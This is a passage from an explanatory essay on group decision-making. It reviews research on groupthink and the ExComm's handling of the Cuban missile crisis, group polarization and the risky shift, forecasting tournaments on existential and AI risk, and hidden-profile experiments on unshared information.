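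The Bay of Pigs and the choice of the blockade have the same score. All eight decisions involved a close-knit group under outside threat, so cohesion and threat do not distinguish the bad decisions from the good ones. Aldag and Fuller report that McCauley found the other six causes 21 times out of a possible 36 in the groupthink decisions (58 percent) and 5 times out of 12 in the careful ones (42 percent). Without Watergate, the first figure falls to 50 percent, and one more cause in either careful decision would then have eliminated the difference.

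McCauley concluded that three causes best predicted groupthink: isolation from outsiders, a leader who promotes his own answer, and members of similar background. He also found that some members had agreed publicly with the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions without being convinced, whereas Janis had put more emphasis on members sincerely adopting the group's view. The two processes need different remedies. Kennedy could learn of Schlesinger's doubts in 1961 by asking him as a meeting broke up, but asking would not help with an adviser who had come to agree sincerely with the group.

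Hindsight can also bias the documents that researchers study. In 1989 Esser and a colleague coded 88 statements from the presidential commission's report on the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Statements that pointed to groupthink were twice as common as statements that pointed away from it, and their share rose during the last day before the launch. But the commission had written its report to explain a disaster, and the researchers had no successful launch for comparison. Groups also tend to argue less as they near any decision, as Aldag and Fuller note.

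### Studies of many crises

One answer to these problems is to study more decisions and have different people judge the process and the outcome. In *Decision Making during International Crises*, Herek, Janis and Huth (1987) scored the decision-making in 19 crises that American presidents faced between 1947 and 1973 for the seven defects on Janis's list, such as surveying too few options or making no plan for failure. Outside experts rated each crisis's effect on vital American interests and on the level of international conflict. Crises with more defects in the decision-making tended to end worse on both measures.

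This supports the last step in Janis's theory, that a defective process leads to a bad outcome. It doesn't show why the process was defective, since a shortage of time or an inexperienced staff could produce the same faults as groupthink. An especially difficult crisis might also cause both hurried deliberation and a bad result. The scorers were reading about famous events and almost certainly knew how they ended.

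David Welch, who had introduced the transcripts of 27 October 1962 with James Blight, used the missile crisis to criticize the 1987 study because it was the study's best-documented case. In *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered* (1989), he argued that the study relied on sources that new evidence had shown to be incomplete, and that this damaged both its conclusions and its criteria. The original team replied in the same issue of the journal with *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1989).

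Rescoring one crisis in 19 would probably not remove the overall pattern, but Welch's criticism raises a more serious doubt about the other 18 scores. If researchers could misjudge the crisis with the fullest records, they could misjudge crises known mainly from memoirs and newspapers at least as easily.

In 1979 the psychologist Philip Tetlock tried to test the theory in a way that left less room for reading the evidence in its favour. He analysed public statements by the leaders in Janis's cases. Leaders in the groupthink cases spoke about the issues in simpler terms and praised their own side more than leaders in his other cases, as Janis would have expected, but they were no harsher about their opponents. However, politicians choose their public words to win support, so a simple speech may follow a complicated private discussion.

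In *Assessing political group dynamics*, Tetlock, Peterson and colleagues (1992) used a Q-sort to analyze historians' accounts of ten decisions. In a Q-sort, a coder sorts a fixed set of cards, each describing a feature of a group, by how well they fit the case. The researchers could then compute how closely the result matched an ideal pattern of groupthink or of careful deliberation. Esser, who calls this the most rigorous study of historical cases, reports that it confirmed Janis's verdict on all seven cases Janis had analyzed. It also placed the British cabinet's appeasement of Hitler with the groupthink cases.

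The groupthink pattern did not fit two American rescue missions, the 1975 recovery of the ship *Mayaguez* from Cambodian forces and the 1980 attempt to free the hostages in Iran. The Iranian result supports the method. The mission failed and eight servicemen died, so coders who looked only at the outcome would have classed it as groupthink, like the Bay of Pigs. An earlier, more casual analysis of the Iran decision had found all eight symptoms of groupthink.

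Tetlock's team also estimated the strength of each causal link in the theory. Faults in a group's structure and procedure were strongly connected to the drive to agree, which was strongly connected to the symptoms of groupthink and, through them, to defects in the decision. Cohesion and a stressful situation were only weakly connected to the drive to agree. However, ten decisions are very few for testing a model with so many parts, and because the coders sorted cards according to historians' books, their ratings reflect the historians' hindsight.

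Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, examined 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993, none of them among Janis's cases, and had 21 foreign policy experts rate the outcomes. The group's structure and its handling of information were both related to how well the decision served national interests and to the level of conflict afterwards. The situation the group faced made very little difference.

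That last finding is encouraging for anyone setting up a crisis committee, because a leader can change the membership and procedure but usually cannot make the emergency less stressful. It agrees with the weak link Tetlock found between the situation and groupthink. McCauley's eight cases support it less, because all of them involved an outside threat.

### Experiments on cohesion and leaders

Researchers can test the theory in a laboratory by creating the supposed causes of groupthink and observing the effects. Matie Flowers published an early experiment of this kind in 1977. Groups of four students had to advise a school that was short of money, faced a possible teachers' strike and employed teachers who were no longer fit to teach. Some groups consisted of friends and others of strangers. Flowers trained the leaders either to invite ideas or to press for their own solution and a unanimous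 decision. Groups with pushy leaders proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts, while friendship made no difference.

In 1985 Carrie Leana compared groups of strangers with groups of students who had worked together in class for 15 weeks. Each group had 20 minutes to decide whom a struggling business should lay off. Groups with directive leaders discussed fewer solutions than the other groups and tended to accept the leader's proposal, although their members agreed with it less in private. The students who knew one another shared more information than the strangers did, the opposite of what Janis predicted.

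Fodor and Smith had found much the same effect of leadership in 1982 without training anyone. They appointed leaders who scored high or low on a measure of the need for power, and groups led by high scorers discussed fewer facts and options. They also tried to create cohesion by offering a prize for the best group, but the prize had no effect on anything they measured.

These experiments give good evidence that a directive leader narrows a discussion, but much weaker evidence that he makes the decision worse. Flowers did not score the quality of her groups' solutions, and Leana's problem had no expert answer for comparison. Aldag and Fuller add that the finding about narrower discussion is partly true by definition, because a leader who promotes one answer and discourages the search for others leaves the group with fewer to consider. This objection does not apply to the gap Leana found between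 public and private agreement, which makes a leader's support look greater than it is.

Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues (1992), in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, produced the clearest laboratory case of bad decisions under something like Janis's conditions. They put 180 students into 60 groups of three and asked them how a factory should deal with an ageing worker who was slowing down an assembly line. To create cohesion, they gave some groups a name such as "Barracuda" and had them list what they had in common. The other groups listed their differences. To create a threat, they set up a video camera and warned some groups that recordings of dysfunctional discussions would become training material for students and companies.

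Two coders graded the solutions from 1 to 7. Hiring extra workers, which the facts of the case ruled out, earned a 1, while rotating the workers every hour earned a 7. The average scores were:

| | Low threat | High threat |
|---|---|---|
| Low cohesion | 2.32 | 3.87 |
| High cohesion | 3.40 | 2.39 |

Cohesion raised the average score by about 1.1 points when the threat was low and reduced it by about 1.5 points when the threat was high. This may explain why other experimenters found no consistent effect of cohesion, since most did not also vary the threat. But groups with neither cohesion nor threat did as badly as groups with both, so a bad decision alone is not enough to identify groupthink.

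The symptoms did not follow Janis's pattern. Members of cohesive groups felt more confident and thought their solutions less risky, but were also more comfortable raising disagreeable points. Neither cohesion nor threat changed the number of options or objectives that members listed. The cohesive, threatened groups therefore reached poor decisions without most of the steps that the theory says lead to them. This may be because people in such groups do not notice or admit that they suppressed disagreement, a possibility that Turner and colleagues had anticipated.

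They preferred to explain the result as self-protection, in which members work together to keep a good opinion of their group. In another experiment, they gave some threatened, cohesive groups a distraction that could serve as an excuse for doing badly. These groups made better decisions than those without an excuse. However, the threat was mild embarrassment, which is much less serious than the fear of causing a war.

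A group's rules also affected how it made decisions, according to experiments that Esser reviews. Kroon and colleagues had students act as prison administrators during a riot and told some groups they would have to answer for their decisions. These groups found it harder to agree, shared influence more evenly and took fewer risks, especially when members were individually accountable. In a second experiment, accountability led men but not women to share influence more evenly. Kameda and Sugimori found that groups made poorer decisions when they had to be unanimous than when a majority was enough.

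### How much of the theory survives

Park (2000), in *A comprehensive empirical investigation of the relationships among variables of the groupthink model*, tested the whole model at once. He videotaped 64 four-person groups, measured all 24 variables in the model and examined 23 of the effects that Janis predicted. Two came out as predicted. According to Aldag, seven were statistically significant in the opposite direction.

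Suppose that none of the 23 effects existed and that each test had the usual 5 percent chance of a false positive, split evenly between the two directions. The average number of results in Janis's favour would then be

23 × 0.025 ≈ 0.6

If the tests had been independent, chance alone would produce two or more favourable results about one time in nine, but would almost never produce seven unfavourable ones. These odds are only rough, because Park's tests came from the same groups and were not independent. Even so, the two successes are weak evidence for the theory, and the seven reversals are a serious problem for it. However, Park assembled his groups for the experiment, so he could not test the effect of the closeness that develops over months of working together.

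Cohesion, which Janis considered essential, has the weakest support in the research overall. Brian Mullen and colleagues combined nine laboratory studies in 1994 and found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions. They found tentative signs that cohesion did harm in larger groups when it came from personal liking rather than commitment to the task. This claim is narrower than Janis's, but it may be the relevant one for a leader who fills a committee with friends.

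Researchers also have trouble measuring the symptoms. The Groupthink Index, a management-training questionnaire, has five questions on each of the eight symptoms. If the questions on a symptom measure the same thing, a person's answers to them should agree closely, giving a reliability score near 1. In a test with 284 people, the whole questionnaire scored 0.70, but the scales for individual symptoms scored between 0.02 and 0.46. In another questionnaire, the eight symptoms fell into only four groups. The symptoms are hard to measure partly because group members know when they held back their own views but have to guess whether others did.

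Turner and Pratkanis estimated in 1998 that researchers had published roughly one empirical study of groupthink a year, which is very few for such a famous idea. The studies since 2020 have not supported the full model. *The Effects of Rudeness on NICU Medical Teams* (2022), a study of neonatal intensive care teams, describes a 14-item measure of group decision-making and finds no evidence that groupthink is a single underlying condition. The experiments in *In no uncertain terms* (2023) found no effect of cohesion on group decisions, but they involved little uncertainty and so did not recreate a crisis.

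The evidence for the role of directive leadership is stronger. *Testing the groupthink model* reports that groups whose leaders promoted their own solutions showed more symptoms of groupthink, discussed fewer facts and decided faster. Choosing members with a tendency to conform made no difference. Both the laboratory and the historical studies suggest that the leader's behaviour and the group's procedure matter, rather than the closeness or character of its members.

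Students solving invented problems feel far less stress than people in a real crisis, so defenders of the theory can discount the experiments. Aldag and Fuller make the same criticism, and also point out that Janis cited none of the experimental work on groupthink in his 1989 book. If only real crises count as evidence, however, the theory depends on historical judgements that hindsight can distort.

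### Did the ExComm escape groupthink?

Janis presented the ExComm as evidence that a better procedure could prevent groupthink among much the same people who had advised Kennedy on the Bay of Pigs. The Q-sort study supported his view, but its coders worked from published accounts, and most of the ExComm tapes were still closed at the time. Many of those accounts drew on participants' memoirs, which contained errors about who said what.

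*The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Qureshi, 2026), a paper for a historians' conference, rejects Janis's favourable view of the ExComm. Qureshi argues that the committee relied on false premises throughout. In her account, its members assumed that Khrushchev had sent the missiles as part of a wider plan against West Berlin, when he was responding to the American missiles in Turkey and to covert operations against Cuba. She also argues that the White House punished dissent by smearing Adlai Stevenson as an appeaser.

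The tapes and minutes make it possible to check the ExComm for each of the seven defects on Janis's list:

| Defect | Evidence that the ExComm avoided it | Evidence that it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Too few options | It discussed five broad courses in the first week | On 27 October it neglected a tighter blockade for hours |
| Little thought about objectives | Kennedy weighed Cuba against Berlin and the alliance | Few members asked why missiles in Cuba were intolerable |
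| Unexamined risks of the preferred course | Kennedy and Dillon said that more missiles would become ready during a blockade | Advisers seldom discussed what a later strike on working missiles would mean |
| No second look at rejected options | Kennedy heard the case for an air strike again on 21 October | Doing nothing never received a serious second hearing |
| Poor search for information | Kennedy questioned the Air Force about how many missiles a strike would destroy | The notes contain no estimate of the chance of destroying them all |
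| Bias towards favourable information | Kennedy kept raising the allies' likely reaction to a war | Most advisers dwelt on the harm a trade would do to NATO |
| No plan for failure | The armed forces prepared for a strike and an invasion | Supporters of the blockade disagreed about what should follow it |

This is a better record than that of 1961, when nobody gave Kennedy a fresh estimate of the final plan's chances, but it is less impressive than Janis believed. His rule requires practically all the symptoms of groupthink to be present, and the ExComm lacked several. Its members did not feel invulnerable, since McNamara warned on the first day that a missile launch would bring chaos to part of the east coast. They reportedly split eleven to six over the blockade, so they could not mistake silence for agreement. However, under such a strict rule, many groups that judge a danger badly will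 not count as cases of groupthink.

Qureshi is largely right about the shared premise. The advisers constantly brought up Berlin and said little about Khrushchev's wish to protect Cuba until Thompson raised it on 27 October. But people can share a false belief because they have read the same reports and lived through the same earlier crises. To attribute the belief to groupthink, a historian would need evidence that someone doubted it and kept quiet, or spoke up and was pressured to stop. General LeMay openly disputed Kennedy's forecast that the Soviets would retaliate in Berlin, though he did not offer a different explanation for the missiles in Cuba.

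Fear for Berlin counted against bombing Cuba as well as against doing nothing. A more accurate view of Soviet motives might have led Kennedy to negotiate earlier, but it might also have made an attack seem safer.

By 27 October Kennedy was no longer acting on the premise. His offer to Khrushchev, including the secret promise about Turkey, dealt with one of the two grievances Qureshi names and much of the other. "Throughout" is therefore too strong for Kennedy, even if it fits several of his advisers.

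She also wrongly describes Stevenson as favouring a peaceful solution short of a blockade. He supported the blockade and wanted to combine it with an offer to negotiate. The worst public attack on him came in December, so it could not have silenced anyone during the crisis.

Dissenters were still treated unequally. Stevenson proposed a concession that Kennedy later made in secret, and an official used the Munich comparison to attack him in the *Saturday Evening Post*. Nobody planted a similar story about LeMay, who had told Kennedy to his face that the President's preferred policy was like Munich. An adviser who read the article would have learned that it was safer to recommend too much force than too little. The article came too late to affect the ExComm's choices in October 1962, but it could have affected what people were willing to say in the next crisis.

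In McCauley's version, groupthink produced the first decision and careful deliberation produced the second. This fits the opening day fairly well, since the group quickly accepted that the missiles had to go. But Kennedy's public warnings in September had committed him before the group existed, which explains the rapid agreement at least as well as the advisers' desire to preserve harmony.

The ExComm's discussions on 27 October are harder to reconcile with the laboratory findings about leaders. Kennedy argued for the Jupiter trade from the morning onwards, but most of his advisers opposed him for much of the day. Based on the experiments, one would expect them to have agreed with him. The leaders Flowers trained had pressed for unanimity as well as for their own solution, whereas Kennedy let his advisers keep disagreeing and took Thompson's advice on how to answer Khrushchev.

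## Group polarization and the judgement of risk

A committee's attitude to risk can change during a discussion even if its leader doesn't push an answer and every member speaks freely. Until the early 1960s, people usually assumed that any change would be towards caution, because a committee would settle on a compromise. James Stoner, a master's student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that groups instead shifted towards risk in *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk* (1961).

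### Stoner's choice dilemmas

Stoner gave male graduate students of management twelve problems, now called choice dilemmas, each involving a choice between a safe course and a riskier one that could turn out better. In one, a person with a secure job for life could move to a new company with an uncertain future. The students had to give the minimum probability of the company proving financially sound that they would require before advising the move. A student who answered "three in ten" was willing to accept more risk than one who answered "seven in ten".

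Each student first answered the problems alone. The students then discussed them in groups and had to agree on an answer to each. Afterwards they answered again in private, and Stoner told them they were free to differ from the group.

Sunstein (1999) reports in *The Law of Group Polarization* that twelve of the thirteen groups generally accepted lower odds of success than their members had wanted beforehand. If groups were equally likely to move either way, at least twelve of thirteen would move towards risk in only about one in 585 experiments. Private answers moved less, with 39 percent shifting towards risk, 16 percent shifting towards caution and 45 percent staying the same.

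Other researchers soon repeated the result with groups of men and groups of women, and it became known as the "risky shift". But some problems reliably made groups more cautious, such as whether a couple should marry or whether a traveller with severe abdominal pain should board a plane.

Members' views before the discussion explained both kinds of shift. Groups moved furthest on problems where their members had already leaned strongly towards risk, and hardly moved where the first answers were near the middle of the scale. Chicago Booth's *Polarization* explains a difference between countries in the same way. American groups became more willing to take risks and Taiwanese groups less willing, because the Americans had started out seeking risk and the Taiwanese avoiding it.

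In 1969 the psychologists Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni showed that discussion has a similar effect on attitudes unrelated to gambling. They had French students discuss President de Gaulle, whom most of them liked, and Americans, whom most of them did not. The students came to think better of de Gaulle and worse of Americans. Experimenters have since found group polarization in verdicts of guilt, ratings of how attractive people look in photographs, and guesses about how far below sea level Sodom lies.

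A shift on a choice dilemma is not necessarily a mistake. By the same arithmetic as for the Bay of Pigs, someone who demands at least a 70 percent chance of success is treating the benefit of success as 43 percent as large as the harm of failure. If discussion lowers the required chance to 50 percent, the person now treats the two as equal. No fact about the company has changed, and nobody can prove either valuation wrong. *Group decision rules and group rationality under risk* calls such problems "judgmental", as opposed to those with a demonstrably correct answer. It also cites earlier experiments in which groups choosing between gambles broke the standard rules of consistent choice as often as individuals did.

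Stoner's students were also advising imaginary people. In *The Group Risky Shift Effect as a Function of Affective Bonds*, Runyan tested whether this mattered by having groups choose a gamble for a real or hypothetical outsider. The groups took about the same risks either way. They took more risk when their members were friends, and when their decision was only advice. A crisis committee that advises a leader may have both features, though no experimenter can recreate the stakes of a possible nuclear war.

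### Why groups polarize

Persuasive-arguments theory is one of psychologists' two main explanations for group polarization. It holds that people who lean towards an option think mostly of reasons for it, but each person thinks of different ones. In a discussion they hear one another's reasons, so each leaves with more reasons for the same side than before.

This can be a sensible way to learn. Suppose that three advisers each have separate evidence that an opponent will back down, and that each piece of evidence alone would raise the probability from 50 to 60 percent, or odds of 3 to 2. If the three pieces are independent, the advisers should multiply the odds:

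(3/2)³ = 27/8 ≈ 3.4 to 1, or about 77 percent

If three advisers are each 60 percent confident in a judgement, based on independent evidence, the group is right to become more confident than any of them was. But if all three relied on the same intelligence report, they have only one piece of evidence and should stay at 60 percent. Advisers who hear two colleagues agree with them may not ask where the colleagues got their information.

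The other explanation is social comparison. People like to think of themselves as suitably bold or prudent compared with those around them. When they find that the others are just as bold or prudent, they move further in that direction to keep the relative position they thought they had. Conformity alone would pull everyone towards the middle of the group, so it can't explain why the whole group moves to one side.

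The two theories make opposite predictions about an evenly divided group. The two sides should move apart if members compare themselves mainly with their own side, but closer together if members respond to new arguments, because each side hears reasons it had not considered. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* describes two experiments on this with 455 students. The gap between the sides shrank greatly. The researchers also found the usual polarization, but it was small by comparison.

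This favours persuasive arguments as the explanation, though it does not rule out social comparison. Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron had argued in 1977 that people shift their positions because they compare themselves with others, and that arguments make the shift easier. Their opponents replied in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* that arguments alone were an adequate explanation.

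In 1986, Daniel Isenberg combined experiments published from 1974 to 1982 in a meta-analysis and found support for both persuasive arguments and social comparison as causes of group polarization. The average correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, was about 0.75 for persuasive arguments and about 0.44 for social comparison. These averages come largely from different experiments, so part of the difference may reflect how strongly the experimenters manipulated each cause.

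Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) tested the effect of repetition by varying how often each member of a group spoke about an issue and heard others speak about it. People who stated their view repeatedly became more extreme, especially in groups whose members took up and repeated one another's arguments. A committee that meets every day for a week gives its members many chances to repeat their own and one another's arguments, even if nobody has anything new to say.

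### How majority rule can produce a shift

A group's decision can be more extreme than its members' views even if they never speak to one another. Suppose that each of five members independently has a 60 percent chance of favouring the risky option. The chance that at least three favour it is the sum of the chances that exactly three, four or five do:

0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 ≈ 68 percent

If each of five members independently has a 60 percent chance of favouring the risky option, a majority vote without discussion selects it 68 percent of the time. With thirteen members, the figure is 77 percent. Someone comparing the members' preferences with the committee's choices might wrongly conclude that discussion had made the members bolder. Majority rule exaggerates caution in the same way. If each of five members has a 40 percent chance of favouring the risky option, the committee chooses it only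 32 percent of the time.

A different voting rule can reverse the effect. If all five members must agree before the group takes a risk, and each is 60 percent likely to favour it, the group will approve it only 8 percent of the time. The outcome then depends heavily on what happens when they cannot agree.

The calculation assumes that the members decide independently. If they have all read the same report and react to it in the same way, the committee will favour the risky option exactly as often as one member would. Voting arithmetic also cannot explain Stoner's results, because his groups had to be unanimous and many of the students' private answers changed. The effect of voting matters most for a committee that decides by vote. A leader who only takes advice can avoid it by considering the members' reasons instead of counting how many favour each option.

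### What the theory predicts about the ExComm

The direction of group polarization depends on the members' initial views, so it gives no general reason to expect crisis committees to be reckless. In an evenly split committee, the two sides should move closer together.

The simplest version of the theory does not fit the ExComm's first week. Most of the talk on the first morning was about bombing, so the members should have become firmer supporters of an air strike, but by the third evening a majority seemed to prefer a blockade. The theory also does not fit 27 October, when several advisers who had opposed the Jupiter trade in the morning came to accept it during the day.

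The ExComm is a weak test of group polarization because it differed from Stoner's groups in several ways. Nobody recorded what the members privately thought before their first meeting, so the early talk of bombing may not have reflected a settled preference. The students in Stoner's study chose a point on a fixed scale, whereas McNamara introduced the blockade as a separate option partway through the discussions. The advisers also received new photographs and estimates during the week, so changes in their views may have come from new information rather than from group discussion.

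It is also unclear which option was riskier. Robert Kennedy thought an air strike was the risky choice, while General LeMay thought the blockade would lead to war and a strike was safer. In a choice dilemma, the experimenter labels one option as safe, but in a real crisis the members may disagree about which option is safe.

Persuasive-arguments theory is consistent with the ExComm's move away from a strike. The first objections, that a strike would miss some missiles and resemble Pearl Harbor, may have been stronger and less familiar than the arguments for it. But this explanation is too easy to give after the fact. To test it properly, a researcher would have to list the arguments each adviser knew on the morning of 16 October and predict the shift from that list.

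The Joint Chiefs fit the theory better. Their group was smaller and more like-minded. By 19 October they had agreed to recommend a massive air strike, although General Taylor resisted an invasion. Eight days later they recommended a strike followed by an invasion. One would expect this shift if men who already favoured force spent a week talking mainly to one another. However, the Soviets had also made more missiles ready by then, which the Chiefs could reasonably treat as a new reason to act.

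The ExComm had a broader mix of views than the Chiefs. By 20 October it also had written cases for both a blockade and a strike, which may have helped limit polarization. Sunstein notes that groups in the political scientist James Fishkin's "deliberative polls", which receive prepared material on each issue, do not systematically polarize. In the usual experiments, the members supply all the arguments themselves, so the side with more supporters supplies more of them.

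### Juries and judges' panels

Some evidence comes from juries and courts, where people are used to making decisions with real consequences, or are at least preparing to make them. Sunstein describes a study in which jurors rated how severely a defendant should be punished, first alone and then together. The jury's rating tended to be higher than the median individual rating when the individual ratings were high, and lower when they were low.

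Sunstein also predicted that three judges with similar leanings might produce a more extreme ruling than any of them would have written alone. He, David Schkade and two other colleagues later examined votes in the United States federal courts of appeals in *Are Judges Political?* (2006). In many areas of law, judges appointed by Republican presidents voted more conservatively, and Democratic appointees more liberally, when the other two judges on the panel were appointed by presidents of the same party. On abortion and the death penalty, a judge's colleagues made little difference, perhaps because judges already held firm views.

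The courts assign judges to panels more or less at random, so the difference probably comes from the other judges on the panel. Polarization may not explain all of it, though. Judges do not record a private vote before they confer, so nobody can measure how far the discussion moved them. An outnumbered judge may also go along with the others to avoid writing a dissent. The practical result is much the same for somebody choosing a committee, because a like-minded panel makes more one-sided decisions than a mixed one in either case.

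### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Choice dilemmas measure how much risk people will accept, not how likely they think a disaster is or whether discussion makes their estimates more accurate. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, addressed those questions more directly. Its 169 participants were specialists in dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and artificial intelligence, and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events a year or two ahead.

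The participants first made forecasts alone, then exchanged written arguments in teams and revised their numbers. The institute paid bonuses for persuasive arguments and for accurately predicting other people's forecasts, because nobody could check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, according to *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an 80,000 Hours interview with the lead researcher.

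The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The figures for all causes come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and the AI figures come from a summary Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute.

| Event by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
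| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that specialists thought extinction from AI about eight times as likely as superforecasters did, and that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's view. They find this hard to explain if participants were carefully weighing evidence, and easier to explain if participants were looking for support for what they already believed, with little fear that events would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI also overestimated how worried others were.

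Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the announcement, one recalled that replies often took more than a week, and by then he had forgotten his own reasoning. His team was made up of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another participant suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn.

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and closer contact. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which brought together eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and talked by video. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the worried group 31. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well by the end.

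The worried group's median estimate of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The worried group's estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 167 times at the end. Many participants said the project's arguments had not caused even these small changes.

This differs from both the polarization Stoner found and the sharp narrowing seen in evenly divided groups of students. The students may have had weak opinions on the problems they discussed and heard many arguments for the first time. The forecasters' estimates depended on broader beliefs. The sceptics assumed the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group thought more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones.

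The two groups disagreed much less over longer periods. For a wider range of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years, the worried group gave a median probability of 40 percent and the sceptics 30 percent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon the danger would come. Two members of a crisis committee could likewise both take a danger seriously and still recommend opposite immediate actions.

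The tournament's participants did not have to make a joint decision, and they had eight weeks, which a crisis committee rarely has. But if a committee's members begin with estimates that differ a hundredfold, a few days of argument will probably not bring those estimates close together. The choice of members may then influence the decision more than their discussion does.

The way a chair asks for estimates can also affect them. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the question used odds instead of percentages. One of the institute's employees thought the tournament's participants would be less susceptible to this effect, but the institute had not tested whether they were.

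### Later forecasts and their accuracy

The Forecasting Research Institute has since checked the 38 of 172 tournament questions whose answers are now known. According to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more so. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists had given it 8.6 percent. AI won gold in July 2025.

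Participants' accuracy on these short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of the long-term risks. A committee therefore cannot settle a dispute about a possible catastrophe by trusting whoever has the better short-term record. It can more usefully take the median of its members' separate estimates. The participants' median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, although it did not beat a simple extrapolation of existing trends.

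Newer surveys suggest that superforecasters have moved closer to specialists in how much impact they expect AI to have. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel surveyed in mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026. Members rated AI's likely impact on society by 2040 on a scale of technological importance, on which electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9. The specialists' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, narrowing the gap between them by about half.

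The panel did not hold a structured debate between the two groups, so events are more likely than persuasion to have caused the change. The sceptics of 2023 had said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their views more than theoretical arguments would.

However, forecasters can expect AI to have a large impact without thinking a catastrophe is likely. In the next round, in May and June 2026, the median specialist put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progressed slowly up to 2030 and 10 percent if it progressed rapidly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives no matching median for superforecasters, so it does not show whether the old disagreement about catastrophe has narrowed too. The superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than the specialists about a lesser danger, an AI-driven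 event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. They put the chance at 70 percent, compared with the specialists' 62 percent.

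## Unshared facts and dissent

Stasser and Titus (1985) found in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* that a like-minded group leaning the wrong way rarely talks itself out of the mistake, even when its members hold the necessary facts between them.

### How a hidden profile works

Suppose three people must choose between options A and B. There are seven facts for A and four for B, each equally convincing. The three all know the four facts for B and one of the facts for A. Each person also knows two facts for A that the others do not.

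| Member | Facts for A | Facts for B |
|---|---|---|
| X | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b2, b3, b4 |
| Y | a1, a4, a5 | b1, b2, b3, b4 |
| Z | a1, a6, a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 |
| All three together | Seven | Four |

Each of the three members knows three facts that favour A and four that favour B, so they all arrive preferring B. If they shared all their facts, they would discover that A is better.

Now suppose that each member has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any given fact he knows. Three people can bring up a shared fact, so the chance that at least one of them does is

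1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66 percent

An unshared fact comes up only 30 percent of the time. On average, the members mention about 2.6 facts for B and 2.5 for A, so B still seems slightly better. A member has to hear at least two new facts for A before he changes his mind, and the chance of that is about 35 percent. That chance is lower if members mainly argue for the option they already prefer.

In the experiment, students read about three candidates for student body president and met in groups of four to choose one. Candidate A had eight good points and each of his rivals had four. When every student read everything, 83 percent of 18 groups chose A. In 38 other groups, each student read about only two of A's good points, although the four students together had all eight. Only seven of these groups (18 percent) chose A, even though the experimenters had warned the students that others in their group might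 have information they lacked. All seven had started with at least two members who favoured him.

Paying people to find the right answer does not solve the problem. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008) repeated the experiment with money at stake and a clear rating for each fact, and their groups did worse than if they had guessed.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and colleagues, 2024) reports that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when members held different facts than when everyone had all the facts. Larger groups typically talked for longer and spent more of that time on facts everyone already had, but did not necessarily make better decisions.

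The meta-analysis also found that groups made better decisions when they brought out more of their unshared facts, with a correlation of 0.56. Decision quality had a correlation of only 0.25 with how much groups focused on those facts, according to *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021). Mentioning an unshared fact therefore seems to matter more than dwelling on it.

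### Why unshared facts count for less

People mention unshared facts less often partly because fewer people know them, as in the example. People also prefer to mention facts that support their own view, and in a hidden profile the unshared facts mostly contradict it. Members then repeat the shared facts more often. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* attributes some of the resulting mistakes to people's failure to allow for this repetition.

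Even when someone mentions an unshared fact, it may not change anyone's mind. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003), in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, gave people partial information about job applicants, then a written discussion containing all the information. The participants hardly ever found the best applicant. People tend to discount facts that contradict their first preference, and they find a fact more persuasive if somebody else confirms it, which nobody can do when only one member knows the fact.

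A member who raises an awkward fact may also make a worse impression. Nicholson's team describe an experiment in which people judged a partner more favourably when he told them things that supported their own choice. Other researchers calculated that almost half of groups would fail to solve a hidden profile even if their members exchanged every fact.

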